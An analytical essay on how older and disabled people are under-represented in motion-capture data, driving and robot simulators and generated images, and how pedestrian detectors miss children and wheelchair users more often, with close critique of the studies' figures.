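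Much current work relies on AMASS because it put many incompatible libraries into one format. *AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) merged 15 collections into 42 hours of movement by 346 people. Three of the collections, including Carnegie Mellon's, supply 71% of the minutes. Each frame contains numbers for body shape, soft tissue and pose. The format described in the paper has no field for age, diagnosis or mobility aid, so a developer using only the AMASS frames would not see these details even if an original collection recorded them.

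To convert a recording, the software first uses 12 frames to estimate the performer's build and where the markers sit on the body. It then goes through the recording frame by frame and looks for the pose with the lowest total penalty. Leaving out the terms for hands and soft tissue, the penalty is

E = λ_D E_D + λ_θ E_θ + λ_u E_u

E_D measures how far the model's markers are from the real ones. E_θ is larger for poses the software treats as implausible, and E_u is larger when the pose changes abruptly. The λs set how much each term counts. Mahmood and colleagues chose most of them using recordings of three people, two of whom were professional models.

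When the cameras lose sight of some markers, the software gives more weight to plausibility, up to 2.25 times the usual value if the missing markers are half as many as the visible ones. This prevents absurd results when a foot disappears from view. But a walking frame or a wheelchair also hides markers, so the software would rely most on typical poses when reconstructing people whose own poses may be unusual. Nobody appears to have measured this distortion, which is probably small when every marker is visible. The cadaver formulas have no role in this step, because the software takes its skeleton from SMPL, whose makers derived it from scans of living people.

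### Who gets recorded

Yu and colleagues surveyed 41 public datasets of people walking, running and making other everyday movements. Of more than 995 participants, they could identify 121 as older adults, all in datasets made for clinical research. Of the 22 general-purpose datasets, 11 included no older adults, and the other 11 did not provide enough information to tell. BioMotion, the collection that contributes the most people to AMASS, is one of the 11 that included no older adults.

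The clinical recordings are hard to reuse for animation. About two in five of the older adults were recorded only from the waist down, because the researchers were studying legs. In one dataset the participants, 22 of them older adults, stood still. None of the datasets with older adults that Yu and colleagues list would suit a developer who wants to animate an old woman reaching for a shelf or getting off a bus.

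The pattern is similar for disability. *Human Movement Datasets* catalogs 704 open datasets from fields ranging from clinical psychology to music. Huang and colleagues report that Olugbade and colleagues, who compiled the catalog, found none in which disabled people play sports, make art or carry out everyday tasks. Disabled people appear in movement data mostly as patients doing a clinical test.

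The capture process explains some of this. Getting to the studio and maneuvering a wheelchair among the equipment can be difficult, and Huang and colleagues also mention communication barriers during recruitment and the session. Software can be another obstacle. Some capture programs can handle a limb difference, but Sloane and colleagues note that other parts of the same system still infer measurements from a standard body. Their proposed traveling studio would address the journey but not the software.

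Even studies of impaired walking can leave out the people with the greatest impairment. *Vision-based Estimation of MDS-UPDRS Gait Scores for Assessing Parkinson's Disease Motor Severity* (2020) used videos of people whose walking was rated on a scale from 0 (normal) to 4 (unable to walk without another person's help). It excluded everyone who scored 4 because they were difficult to film. That left 30 exams from 30 people, and 21 of those exams had a score of 1.

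Newer datasets fill specific gaps. The *Full-Body IMU-Based Motion Dataset of Daily Tasks by Older and Younger Adults* has 32 people, some aged 66 to 75 and the rest 19 to 28, performing 30 everyday tasks in sensor suits. The older group was healthy, and some tasks involved imaginary objects. The *Human Activity Recognition Dataset for Pedestrians with Mobility Disabilities* (2026) covers crutches, walkers, and manual and electric wheelchairs. Its phone and smartwatch data is enough to recognize that someone is using crutches but not to reconstruct the whole body. The Stanford FAIR Center, which works on rehabilitation, has released 300 hours of laboratory movement data, about seven times as much as AMASS, aiming to better represent people with movement limitations.

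### Atypical gait in numbers

Clinicians describe walking with a few measurements. Step length is the distance from the heel print of one foot to the next heel print of the other. Cadence is the number of steps per minute, and multiplying it by the average step length gives speed. Asymmetry is how much the left and right steps differ. Variability is how much a measurement changes from one step to the next, usually given as a standard deviation. The figures below are illustrative and describe a typical walker and a person whose right leg is weak after a stroke.

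| Measurement | Typical walker | Person after a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Left step | 0.70 m | 0.40 m |
| Right step | 0.70 m | 0.28 m |
| Cadence | 120 steps/min | 90 steps/min |
| Speed | 1.40 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Longer step ÷ shorter step | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Variability (standard deviation ÷ average step) | 3% | 10% |

Slowing down a recording of the typical walker would match the speed in the second column, 0.51 meters per second, but none of the column's other values. Recording more healthy old people wouldn't capture the limp either. Yu and colleagues point out that as people age, they generally walk more slowly and less consistently, and their knees bend through a smaller range, but the difference between left and right in straight walking is not related to age.

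A program trained on typical walking is liable to treat these differences as measurement error. Suppose that it has to judge how far a person's knee bends from a blurred image. In its training data, knees bend by 60 degrees on average at this point in the step, with a standard deviation of 5. The image suggests 35 degrees, but images this blurred are typically off by 10. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty:

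(60/25 + 35/100) / (1/25 + 1/100) = 55 degrees

The program reports an almost normal knee. For most people in its training data, this correction would be right, because a reading of 35 would usually be a mistake. For someone with a stiff knee, it removes what makes their walk different. Training neural networks to minimize average error pushes them toward similar behavior, though they do not carry out this calculation explicitly. A sharper image would shift the answer toward 35, so the bias should be worst when the person is far away, poorly lit or partly hidden.

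Ordinary data cleaning can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues discarded jittery recordings and smoothed the rest with a filter that suppresses movement faster than five cycles per second, a common step in biomechanics. Their recordings came from a general-purpose library, so the cleaning probably lost little. But Parkinson's tremor is typically four to six cycles per second, so the same filter would weaken or remove much of it.

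### Acted, clinical and generated gait

Some libraries asked younger people to act old. Yu and colleagues found four that do this, with about 12 minutes of forward walking in total. In the Carnegie Mellon library, for instance, two performers recorded clips with labels such as "elderlyman". The table compares acted and normal walking in each library. The variability column shows the standard deviation of speed divided by the average speed, calculated from Yu and colleagues' values.

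| Library | Acted speed as a share of normal | Knee range, normal → acted | Variability of speed, normal → acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 32% | 42° → 15° | 14% → 16% |
| Xia and colleagues | 84% | 38° → 26° | 12% → 20% |
| BFA | 68% | 37° → 21° | 41% → 25% |
| 100style | 33% | 41° → 33° | 31% → 30% |

The actors got the direction of the main changes right by slowing down and bending their knees less, but they got other details wrong. In the Carnegie Mellon clips, cadence rose from 109 to 144 steps per minute when it should have fallen. Given the drop in speed, those steps must have been about a quarter of the normal length. In the recordings by Xia and colleagues, steps were a little over half as wide as normal, although older people tend to keep their usual width or widen it for balance.

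Yu and colleagues also object that in three libraries, speed varied far less in the acted walking than in the normal walking, which would imply better balance. This argument is weaker because they compared raw standard deviations, which tend to shrink when a person walks more slowly. Relative to speed, only BFA shows a clear drop in variation. All of these results come from a few minutes of walking, so they are better evidence that acting can mislead than of how badly it usually does. The practice extends beyond animation. Harvey and colleagues found that researchers often train fall-detection systems on healthy actors imitating an abnormal gait.

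Recordings of real patients avoid this problem, but many don't capture the whole body. *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence in Gait-Based Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis* (2024) lists, among others, a collection with 93 Parkinson's patients and another covering Parkinson's, Huntington's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Much of this data comes from force sensors under the feet, which record when and how hard each foot landed. An animator also needs the movements of the arms, trunk and knees. Exceptions include a full-body dataset from 2023 that includes 50 stroke survivors.

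CARE-PD, a collection of Parkinson's gait recordings from several clinical sites, is in SMPL format. This format leaves out the patient's face and clothing, and lets a developer put the same walk on a different body. But SMPL represents only the body, so a developer would have to add a patient's cane separately. If a clinic has only video, software must first estimate the poses, and if that software learned from people with typical gaits, it may partly correct the unusual gait that the clinic wanted to preserve.

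Another option is to generate atypical gait with style transfer, in which a program learns the difference between neutral and styled versions of a movement and applies it to new recordings. Researchers built three of the four libraries in the table for this kind of work. A program that learns "old" from them will copy the actors' mistakes into everything it produces, so the method needs recordings of people who actually move that way. Even then, adding more data may not help. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026) concludes that whether extra movement data improves estimates of Parkinson's severity depends on what the collection contains.

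### Robots that copy the recordings

Humanoid robots learn from many of the same recordings. The German database that copied Carnegie Mellon's library belongs to a humanoid robotics laboratory, and another version of the library is sorted for imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying examples. Developers first retarget the recordings, adjusting a person's joint angles to fit a robot with different proportions and joint limits. They then train the robot's controller as SONIC was trained, by rewarding it for staying close to the recording.

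A common form of the reward is exp(−e²/s²), where e is the distance between the robot's limb and the recorded one, and s sets how much error to tolerate. With s at 0.2 meters, an error of 0.1 meters gives a reward of 0.78 out of 1, and an error of 0.4 meters gives 0.02. The robot therefore learns whatever gait is in the recordings. It learns to walk symmetrically if every recorded walker does, but it can learn to limp if the recordings include a limp.

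Makers of a robot with two identical legs usually want it to walk symmetrically. Because this data includes no disabled walkers, the robot has none to imitate, which might matter if it has to demonstrate exercises to a patient or keep moving with a damaged joint. This doesn't necessarily make the robot worse at detecting disabled people, because it normally detects people with a separate program trained on camera images or other sensor data.

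The two problems are connected when developers use the same recordings to animate the synthetic people used to train a perception program, as the SURREAL researchers did with the Carnegie Mellon library. A robot's perception could also suffer if one model both controls its body and predicts what nearby people will do, because the model would learn how people move from the same narrow set of walkers.

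## Which people appear in driving and robot simulators?

Most developers add pedestrians to a simulated street by choosing character assets, ready-made 3D people with clothes and animations, from the simulator's built-in library. If the library has no old people or wheelchair users, the training data and tests won't have any either unless somebody adds them. CARLA, the driving simulator that ARCANE-PedSynth runs on, is the easiest to check because its source code and release announcements are public.

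### CARLA's characters

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report in *X-World* that version 0.9.10 of CARLA had 28 pedestrian models, 22 adults and six children. The simulator had no support for mobility aids, so they built their own wheelchairs and canes. In August 2021, version 0.9.12 added a second generation of pedestrians with a range of clothing, body shapes and skin colors, according to corkyw10's *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (2021). The announcement has no information about their height, weight, age or disability.

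Simulated skin can look unrealistic even when it comes in a wide range of colors. Theodore Kim, a computer scientist at Yale who used to work at Pixar, argued in Newsday, apparently in 2021, that graphics researchers designed their methods around the soft glow of pale skin and the glints in long, straight hair, and had studied the shine of dark skin and the look of Afro-textured hair less systematically. Kim saw the same flaws in images from companies that sold synthetic people for AI training. The article contains no measurements, so it is a good reason to check how dark skin looks in a simulator, but it isn't evidence that unrealistic skin causes cars to miss Black pedestrians.

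CARLA's *PedestrianParameters.h* (2026), a file in the current source code, has entries for each character's gender, age group (child, teenager, adult or elderly), speeds, and ability to use a wheelchair, but not for height, weight or gait. Developers can therefore find children by label but have to pick out heavy pedestrians by eye. The "elderly" category may be empty, and any characters in it may not walk like old people.

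### One wheelchair

CARLA gained a wheelchair in version 0.9.16, released in September 2025. Marc Teuber, Andreas Graf and Hamza Ben Haj Ammar from the company Itemis contributed it. According to MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), including wheelchair users in training data helps prevent programs from mistaking them for cyclists or people on other kinds of personal transport. That mistake could be dangerous, because a car that takes a wheelchair user for a cyclist may expect them to travel faster or keep to the road. The announcement has no figures on how often this happens or how much the new wheelchair helps.

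In CARLA, the wheelchair is a separate object. According to the *AWalkerBase Class Reference*, the simulator creates an ordinary pedestrian, then attaches the chair and switches the person to a sitting animation. It enlarges the box around the person to allow for the chair. It also relabels the figure, because newly attached parts have no label in the images that record what each pixel shows.

Users can vary the person in the wheelchair without modeling anyone new, because it works with most of the existing characters. But the release added only one model of wheelchair, and a detector trained on it might learn to recognize that chair instead of wheelchairs in general. The announcement mentions no walkers, crutches or canes. Researchers who need a wider range have had to build their own tools, such as X-World and DiverSim, a simulator designed to produce more varied pedestrians.

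Users also have to switch the wheelchair on for each pedestrian. If the wheelchair files are missing, the simulator logs a warning and leaves the pedestrian on foot, so someone who asks for 500 wheelchair users and doesn't read the log could get 500 walking pedestrians instead.

Additions to CARLA don't immediately reach the datasets researchers make with it. Riaz and colleagues published ARCANE-PedSynth in May 2026, eight months after the wheelchair was released, but their software uses CARLA 0.9.13, which doesn't include the wheelchair.

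### How CARLA's pedestrians move

CARLA's *Actors and blueprints* describes the usual way to add a pedestrian.

1. The user picks a character from the library.
2. The simulator supplies a random point on a sidewalk and places the character there, as long as nothing is in the way.
3. The user attaches an invisible controller and gives it a destination and, optionally, a maximum speed. The default is 1.4 meters per second.
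4. The controller walks the character to the destination and then on to another random point.

The sample code picks each person's maximum speed at random between 1 and 2 meters per second. The stroke survivor in the earlier example walks at 0.51 meters per second, about half the lowest value in that range. A user can easily enter a lower number, but to add the limp, they have to control the character's skeleton directly.

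The controller also tends to keep people off the road. Riaz and colleagues attribute CARLA's 9% crossing rate to its map of walkable areas, which treats roads as obstacles.

When CARLA's pedestrians do cross, they show only some of the ways real people respond to traffic. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026), CARLA's default walker shows three of ten behaviors that earlier studies documented in real pedestrians.

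| Behavior of real pedestrians | CARLA's default walker |
|---|---|
| Hesitate before crossing | Yes |
| Accept smaller gaps after a long wait | No |
| Cross more readily when the next car is more seconds away | No |
| For the same number of seconds, cross more readily if the car is faster | No |
| Cross more readily when a yielding car approaches slowly | No |
| Cross more readily when a car stops farther away | No |
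| Give up on a crossing and return to the curb | Yes |
| Run forward or step back to avoid a car | No |
| Cross all the lanes in one go | Yes |
| Cross lane by lane, waiting in between | No |

Some of the missing behaviors, such as waiting between lanes, may be especially important for people who need longer to cross. But the list comes from studies of pedestrians in general and doesn't include crossing slowly at a steady pace.

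Riaz and colleagues added several behaviors with software that switches off CARLA's controller and steers each pedestrian directly. A pedestrian stops if a vehicle comes within three meters of the path just ahead. It may then wait in the road or, if it is early in the crossing, turn back. The elderly character hesitates for one to two seconds, and the young one for 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The software's commands set only direction and speed, so they can make the elderly character slow and cautious but can't give it an atypical gait.

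Wang and colleagues instead trained a simulated pedestrian to make its own decisions. It estimates the distance to nearby vehicles with some error, and every 0.3 seconds it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back. The rewards used in training balanced safety against the time and effort of crossing. The model learned all ten behaviors in the table without a hand-written rule for each.

The model's settings describe a standing adult whose eyes are 1.6 meters above the ground and who takes 0.35 seconds on average to begin a new movement. A child or a wheelchair user sees the road from lower down, and some people can't run or step back. Researchers could change these settings and retrain the model, which might produce believable disabled pedestrians. They would need studies of how disabled people cross roads to check the result.

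Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) took the pedestrian movements in *HABIT* from recordings of real people. They started with about 30,000 motions from AMASS's motion-capture collections and online videos, and kept 4,730 that suited a street. To choose these, they looked for descriptions that mentioned walking or similar movement, then checked the motions by eye. They converted the joint rotations to fit CARLA's characters and tested three driving programs around these pedestrians. InterFuser had no collisions on CARLA's standard test, the Leaderboard, but 5.24 per kilometer on HABIT. The other two had 7.19 and 7.43.

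These figures aren't estimates of how often such a car would hit someone on a real road. HABIT's pedestrians steer around walls and parked cars but not moving vehicles, and many start to cross because the car is approaching. The test therefore differs from the standard one in more than how realistically people move.

In a follow-up experiment that is more informative about training data, Ramesh and colleagues had every pedestrian cross from left to right. InterFuser kept predicting that they would go from right to left, and its collisions rose to 8.35 per kilometer. The researchers attribute this to an imbalance in its training data. A program that can fail to learn that people cross from the left could plausibly also fail to learn that some people cross very slowly, but the researchers didn't test that.

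HABIT expands the range of movements CARLA's pedestrians make much more than the range of people they represent. Most of its movements come from the AMASS archive, so they share its gaps in age and disability. HABIT's conversion process works on any movement in SMPL format, so a developer could try it on CARE-PD's recordings of Parkinson's patients.

HABIT's injury estimates also ignore differences between bodies. Ramesh and colleagues calculate the probability of a serious injury from the impact speed v, in meters per second:

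P = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v))

At 10 meters per second (36 kilometers per hour), the formula gives the same result, 43%, for a child, a healthy adult and a frail 80-year-old. CARLA itself uses a cruder rule, under which a pedestrian dies if a vehicle touches them at half a meter per second or more.

Other driving tools have similar gaps. In AWSIM, a simulator from TIER IV, a simple controller makes pedestrians repeatedly walk a set distance in a set direction. *Pedestrian Archetypes Extension* (2026) builds on an earlier set of 12 pedestrian types, each a collection of behaviors, for testing the safety of self-driving cars. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Archetypes* now lists 18, including the Blind, the Elderly, the Kid, the Con Artist and the Influencer, but none named for wheelchair users.

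### People in robot simulators

Robot simulators put people in homes, shops and warehouses, where a robot may work within arm's reach of them. Habitat 3.0 has 12 body shapes and a single walking cycle.

Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, has an extension that adds animated people to places such as shops, warehouses and traffic intersections. Ramesh and colleagues, who consulted its documentation in July 2025, describe the people's actions as basic and scripted. They note that Omniverse, the NVIDIA platform beneath Isaac Sim, can also blend recorded human movements, so users aren't necessarily limited to the supplied animations. They compare how simulated people behave and don't establish whether NVIDIA's characters include anyone old, very large or disabled.

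Newer platforms are hard to compare by avatar count alone. SONG's 500 avatars could have 500 different builds and gaits, or they could be a few bodies in many outfits.

The bodies in a simulator affect what a robot can learn there about how much room to give people. Someone in a wheelchair takes up more floor than a person standing and can't step sideways to let a robot pass. Someone on crutches needs room for the crutches as well as their feet. A robot that practices only among people walking unaided can't learn this in the simulator, although its makers may teach it in other ways.

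Sharing characters between simulators could reduce the work of adding people. MattRoweEAIF announced that CARLA 0.9.16 can export environments and assets for use in Isaac Sim. The announcement lists geometry, materials, textures and metadata but not animations, so an exported wheelchair user might not move.

### Scenes from generative models

Generative video models, such as Waymo's world model, can produce driving scenes without a library of characters. CARLA 0.9.16 works with another, NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer1, which restyles a finished CARLA video to match a written prompt. MattRoweEAIF promises "massive diversity augmentation", but the examples of what the model can vary are architecture, vehicles, weather and lighting, not people. Since the model starts from an existing video, it presumably keeps most of the pedestrians' positions and movements. A developer could then turn a scene with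 five brisk walkers into a thousand videos that all show five brisk walkers.

The same release supports NVIDIA NuRec, which reconstructs a real street from sensor recordings so that users can view it from new angles or change a vehicle's path slightly. Users don't have to model people by hand, but any people in the reconstruction would be those who were there when the sensors passed, so wheelchair users will be rare in the reconstructed streets if they are rare in the recordings.

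Waymo's world model can go further and invent pedestrians. The person in a T-rex costume shows that it can generate an unusual pedestrian on request. Outsiders can't tell from a company's selected examples whether the model represents disabled people well. They would need to know how often disabled people appear without being requested, and whether they move realistically when they are requested.

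### Disability in generated images

The closest available measurements come from text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a still picture. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, in July 2025. Each model generated 100 images of "a person with a disability" and 100 for each of three specific prompts. A separate program, CLIP, converted each image into a list of numbers describing its content, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

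| Images compared with "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In both models, the generic images most resembled those of mobility impairment, and the gap was wider in Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP scores also depend on backgrounds and lighting, so they aren't a direct count of wheelchairs. Both models are well behind the best image generators of late 2026.

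*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tested a much larger set of 17 models, including two closed ones from Google and OpenAI. Its benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, has 352 prompts, divided equally between seven disability terms and a comparison with no disability. Some prompts name only a person, while others add a setting, such as a museum, or an activity, such as reading a book. Each model generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 119,680 images.

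A program cut out the largest person in each image and sorted the cutouts into ten groups by visual similarity. In two of the groups, "wheelchair" and "elderly" were among the most common words in automatically written captions. Based on the published percentages, an estimated 81% of the images for "mobility impaired" fell into those two groups, compared with 73% for "disabled" and 15% for "impaired". The choice of word clearly makes a large difference, although some images in the two groups may not contain a wheelchair.

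The people in images for "disabled" also tended to be older. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often in these images as in the comparison images, while young white women appeared about a third as often. The exact ratios are uncertain because another AI model classified each person's age, race and gender. The benchmark was too large for disabled people to check the images.

If driving-scene models behave the same way, a developer who asks for disabled pedestrians will get mostly older people in wheelchairs, and still see few younger disabled people or people with canes, walkers or a limp.

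That is only a hypothesis, because evidence from still images may not apply to driving video. Driving models may learn mainly from road footage instead of captioned internet pictures, and their users may specify a road layout or a maneuver without mentioning disability. A still picture also can't show whether someone moves realistically. Researchers could test the hypothesis by generating several hundred street videos with no mention of disability and several hundred with a generic prompt, then counting the mobility aids in each set and comparing the people's movements with real recordings.

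### Companies' private libraries

Outsiders can't make a similar inventory for most commercial developers, because the companies' character libraries are not public. Even a company that started with CARLA may have added its own characters, so disabled characters missing from the public version may still be in the company's library.

To know who appears in a simulator, outsiders would need a list of its characters and also how often each one appears, how fast it moves and what it does in traffic. A company with one wheelchair user among 100 characters could include that character in every test or never use it.

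## Do pedestrian detectors miss some people more often than others?

Pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than adults. They may also miss wheelchair users more often than people on foot, but the best evidence for that is one small test on simulated images. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for old people, very large people or people with limb differences.

These studies all test downloadable detectors and score each camera image separately. The miss rates below therefore show whether standard detectors do worse on some groups than on others, not how often a robotaxi fails to detect a person.

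Papers on this subject often use "percent" for two different comparisons. If a detector misses 20% of adults and 30% of children, the gap is 10 percentage points, and the detector is 50% more likely to miss a child than an adult. All gaps below are in percentage points.

### Children

In an early test, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), Brandão labeled the people in a set of urban photographs as children or adults, then compared the published results of 33 detection methods. Twenty-seven missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. Among those 24, the miss rate for children was on average 7 percentage points higher than the rate for adults, or about 1.4 times as high. The paper prints the gap as "0.07 percentage points", but 0.07 is a fraction, since a gap of 0.07 points couldn't produce a ratio of 1.4 at these miss rates.

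The 24 out of 24 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method ran on the same 589 boxes, of which 7%, or about 41, showed children. If a few of those children were in awkward poses or poor light, most methods would miss the same ones. The paper's significance test treats the methods as the sample, so it shows that the gap is consistent across methods, not that it would recur with other children. The photographs also weren't taken from cars, and only two of the 33 methods used the deep neural networks that are now standard. Those two had an average gap of 11 points.

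Li, Sarro and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), originally titled *Unveiling the Blind Spots*. They took 8,311 images from four collections recorded by cameras on cars. Two people independently labeled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team excluded anyone whose bounding box was less than 50 pixels tall and anyone largely hidden from view, which left 19,524 adults and 591 children. They then ran eight deep-learning detectors, four made for objects in general and four for pedestrians.

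On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, so they were 85% more likely to miss a child. The abstract gives the gap as "20.14%", which is the difference in percentage points but could be misread as 20% more likely. With 591 children, chance could shift a 44% miss rate by about 4 points either way, so it can't explain a 20-point gap.

The average hides large differences between detectors. The table's figures for adults come from a check in which Li and colleagues used a random 80% of the adults.

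| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

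A gap between groups is a reason to investigate a detector, but a poor basis for choosing one. Cascade R-CNN and Faster R-CNN have the worst ratios, missing children five times as often as adults, yet they also miss the fewest children. CSP has the smallest gap but misses nearly twice as many children as either of them. Brandão noticed the same pattern in the 2019 results, where the most accurate method missed children nearly twice as often as adults but still found more children than the next-best method did.

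Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with progressively fewer adults, down to a fifth of the original number, and the gap hardly changed. The gap therefore did not come from having 33 times as many adults as children in the test. The repeated comparisons did not test whether a shortage of children in the training images caused it, because they used the same detectors.

Detectors missed children more often than adults, by 22.45 percentage points in the day and 25.48 at night. Both gaps are larger than the overall gap of 20.14 because detectors do worse on everyone at night, and the night-time collection contains 21% of the adults but only 12% of the children. The overall figure therefore compares adults in somewhat harder conditions with children in easier ones, which understates the disadvantage for children in the same lighting.

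Rain made detection worse, but the average gap stayed at about 21 points. In rain, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain might reduce the bias. A simpler explanation is that the rainy images contain very few children. Every detector's miss rate for children is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if there were 20 of them. With a sample that small, a miss rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so even a 20-point gap may not be statistically significant.

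### How a skin-tone gap disappeared

The first version of the same study, from August 2023, was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. In the current version, detectors miss light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often, by 0.44 percentage points. Both figures come from a single collection of images, with labels for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people.

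Almost all of the original gap came from two detectors. YOLOX missed 38.78% of the dark-skinned pedestrians and 8.08% of the light-skinned ones, and RetinaNet missed 38.78% and 10.76%. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points. In the revised results, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss between 2% and 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians at every level of image contrast.

The revision also changed the general-purpose detectors' miss rates for children, but the rates for the four pedestrian-specific detectors are identical to two decimal places. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have rerun or rescored the general-purpose detectors. The original skin-tone gap most likely came from a fault in how they first evaluated two of those detectors, although the fault can't be identified from the numbers. The gap for children barely changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points, because all eight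 detectors had contributed to it.

The withdrawn figure of 7.52 still appears in Biometric Update's *autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*, and IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* describes "alarming disparities" based on the same version of the study. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, also cite the study under its original title as evidence that older detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin.

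The revised figure doesn't rule out that skin tone sometimes matters. Pathiraja and colleagues tested a detector called DETR on a collection of general photographs with skin-tone labels, and it found lighter-skinned people more often. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker-skinned people. Because the result reversed with the choice of photographs, it is weak evidence in either direction. In simulation, skin tone made little difference, but they used just one character for each tone, with only the face and hands uncovered.

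### Wheelchairs, canes and crutches

The most direct comparison of people with and without mobility aids comes from *DiverSim*, a 2025 paper by Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues that introduces a simulator of the same name. The simulator takes its characters from CARLA and gives them mobility aids. The researchers recorded the crutch user's movements with a Microsoft Kinect (a consumer motion sensor), wrote code for the white-cane user's movements, and animated the wheelchair user themselves. They bought the animations for ordinary walking and for walking with a stick from an online marketplace.

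The researchers generated 1,000 images of people at a crosswalk in sunny weather, seen from the front of a stationary car, with a balanced mix of mobility aids, genders and ethnicities. They ran YOLOv5s, a small version of a 2020 detector, which had been trained on ordinary photographs to recognize people. They left the smallest boxes around people out of the comparison because human labelers would probably have missed those people too.

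| Mobility aid | Recall | People missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 29 |
| White cane | 0.742 | 26 |
| Crutches | 0.725 | 28 |
| Walking stick | 0.688 | 31 |
| Wheelchair | 0.513 | 49 |

The detector missed about half of the wheelchair users, a rate 20 percentage points higher than for people with no mobility aid. The differences among the other groups are small and go in both directions, so there is no sign here that a cane or crutches make someone harder to detect.

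The wheelchair result is large enough to take seriously, but it may not carry over to real streets. The detector missed 29% of unaided pedestrians in bright sunshine, which suggests that it performed poorly on the simulated images in general. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues acknowledge this gap between simulated and real images. If the simulated wheelchair looks less realistic than the simulated people on foot, the detector could miss wheelchair users more often for that reason alone. The 1,000 images also show the same crosswalk with a limited set of people, so they contain far less variety than 1,000 separate street scenes.

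In some of the misses, the detector may have drawn a box in roughly the right place that fell short of the 50% overlap threshold. When Huang and colleagues tested a standard program on real photographs of wheelchair users, its boxes were often inaccurate even when it detected the person. An inaccurate box is still a problem for a car, but a smaller one than no box.

Viewing angle probably also matters. Huang and colleagues observe that a wheelchair user facing the camera looks much like any other seated person, and ordinary photographs contain plenty of seated people. From behind or from the side, the chair hides more of the body. DiverSim's single recall figure combines all the angles at which people passed the car.

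On real images, wheelchair users were among the easiest people to detect. *PMMA* filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot, using a camera on a four-meter pole. It took seven detectors already trained on ordinary photographs, trained them further on part of this footage, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the three best detectors' average precision for some of the categories.

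| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user, alone | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Walker user, walking | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 |

YOLOv5s only had to find people, whereas the detectors in Montreal also had to classify each pedestrian by type. The Montreal detectors often labeled a cane user as a pedestrian without an aid, because a cane is thin and hard to see. That lowers the score for cane users, but a car would still detect a person. The low scores are therefore not evidence that detectors overlook people with canes, though they would matter for a system that tries to recognize canes in order to give their users more time.

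The high scores for wheelchair users show that sitting in a wheelchair does not make a person inherently difficult to detect, at least from that height and for a detector trained on similar examples. The scores are probably higher than they would be in a street test, because the training and test footage came from the same parking lot on the same day, with only three wheelchairs. The volunteers were graduate students who did not use mobility aids in daily life, so their posture and movements may also differ from those of regular wheelchair users.

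*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes another collection of real images, more than 17,000 in total, that includes wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all filmed indoors in places such as hospitals. It also mentions a set of 5,819 images that adds mobility scooters. DiverSim's comparison still has to be repeated on real streets, with several current detectors and people who use the aids every day. The wheelchair boxes in nuScenes could be a starting point, although many of them may be repeated views of the same few people.

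### Pose and gait

Detectors also do better on some postures than on others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. The images came with the positions of each person's joints, so the researchers could sort people by posture automatically. They classed legs as parallel if neither knee bent more than 12 degrees and the legs spread no more than 10 degrees apart, and elbows as straight unless at least one bent 90 degrees or more.

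| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Parallel legs, compared with spread or bent legs | 6.8 points higher |
| Straight elbows, compared with a bent elbow | 4.9 points higher |
| Side view, compared with front view | 3.0 points higher |
| Side view, compared with back view | 6.3 points higher |

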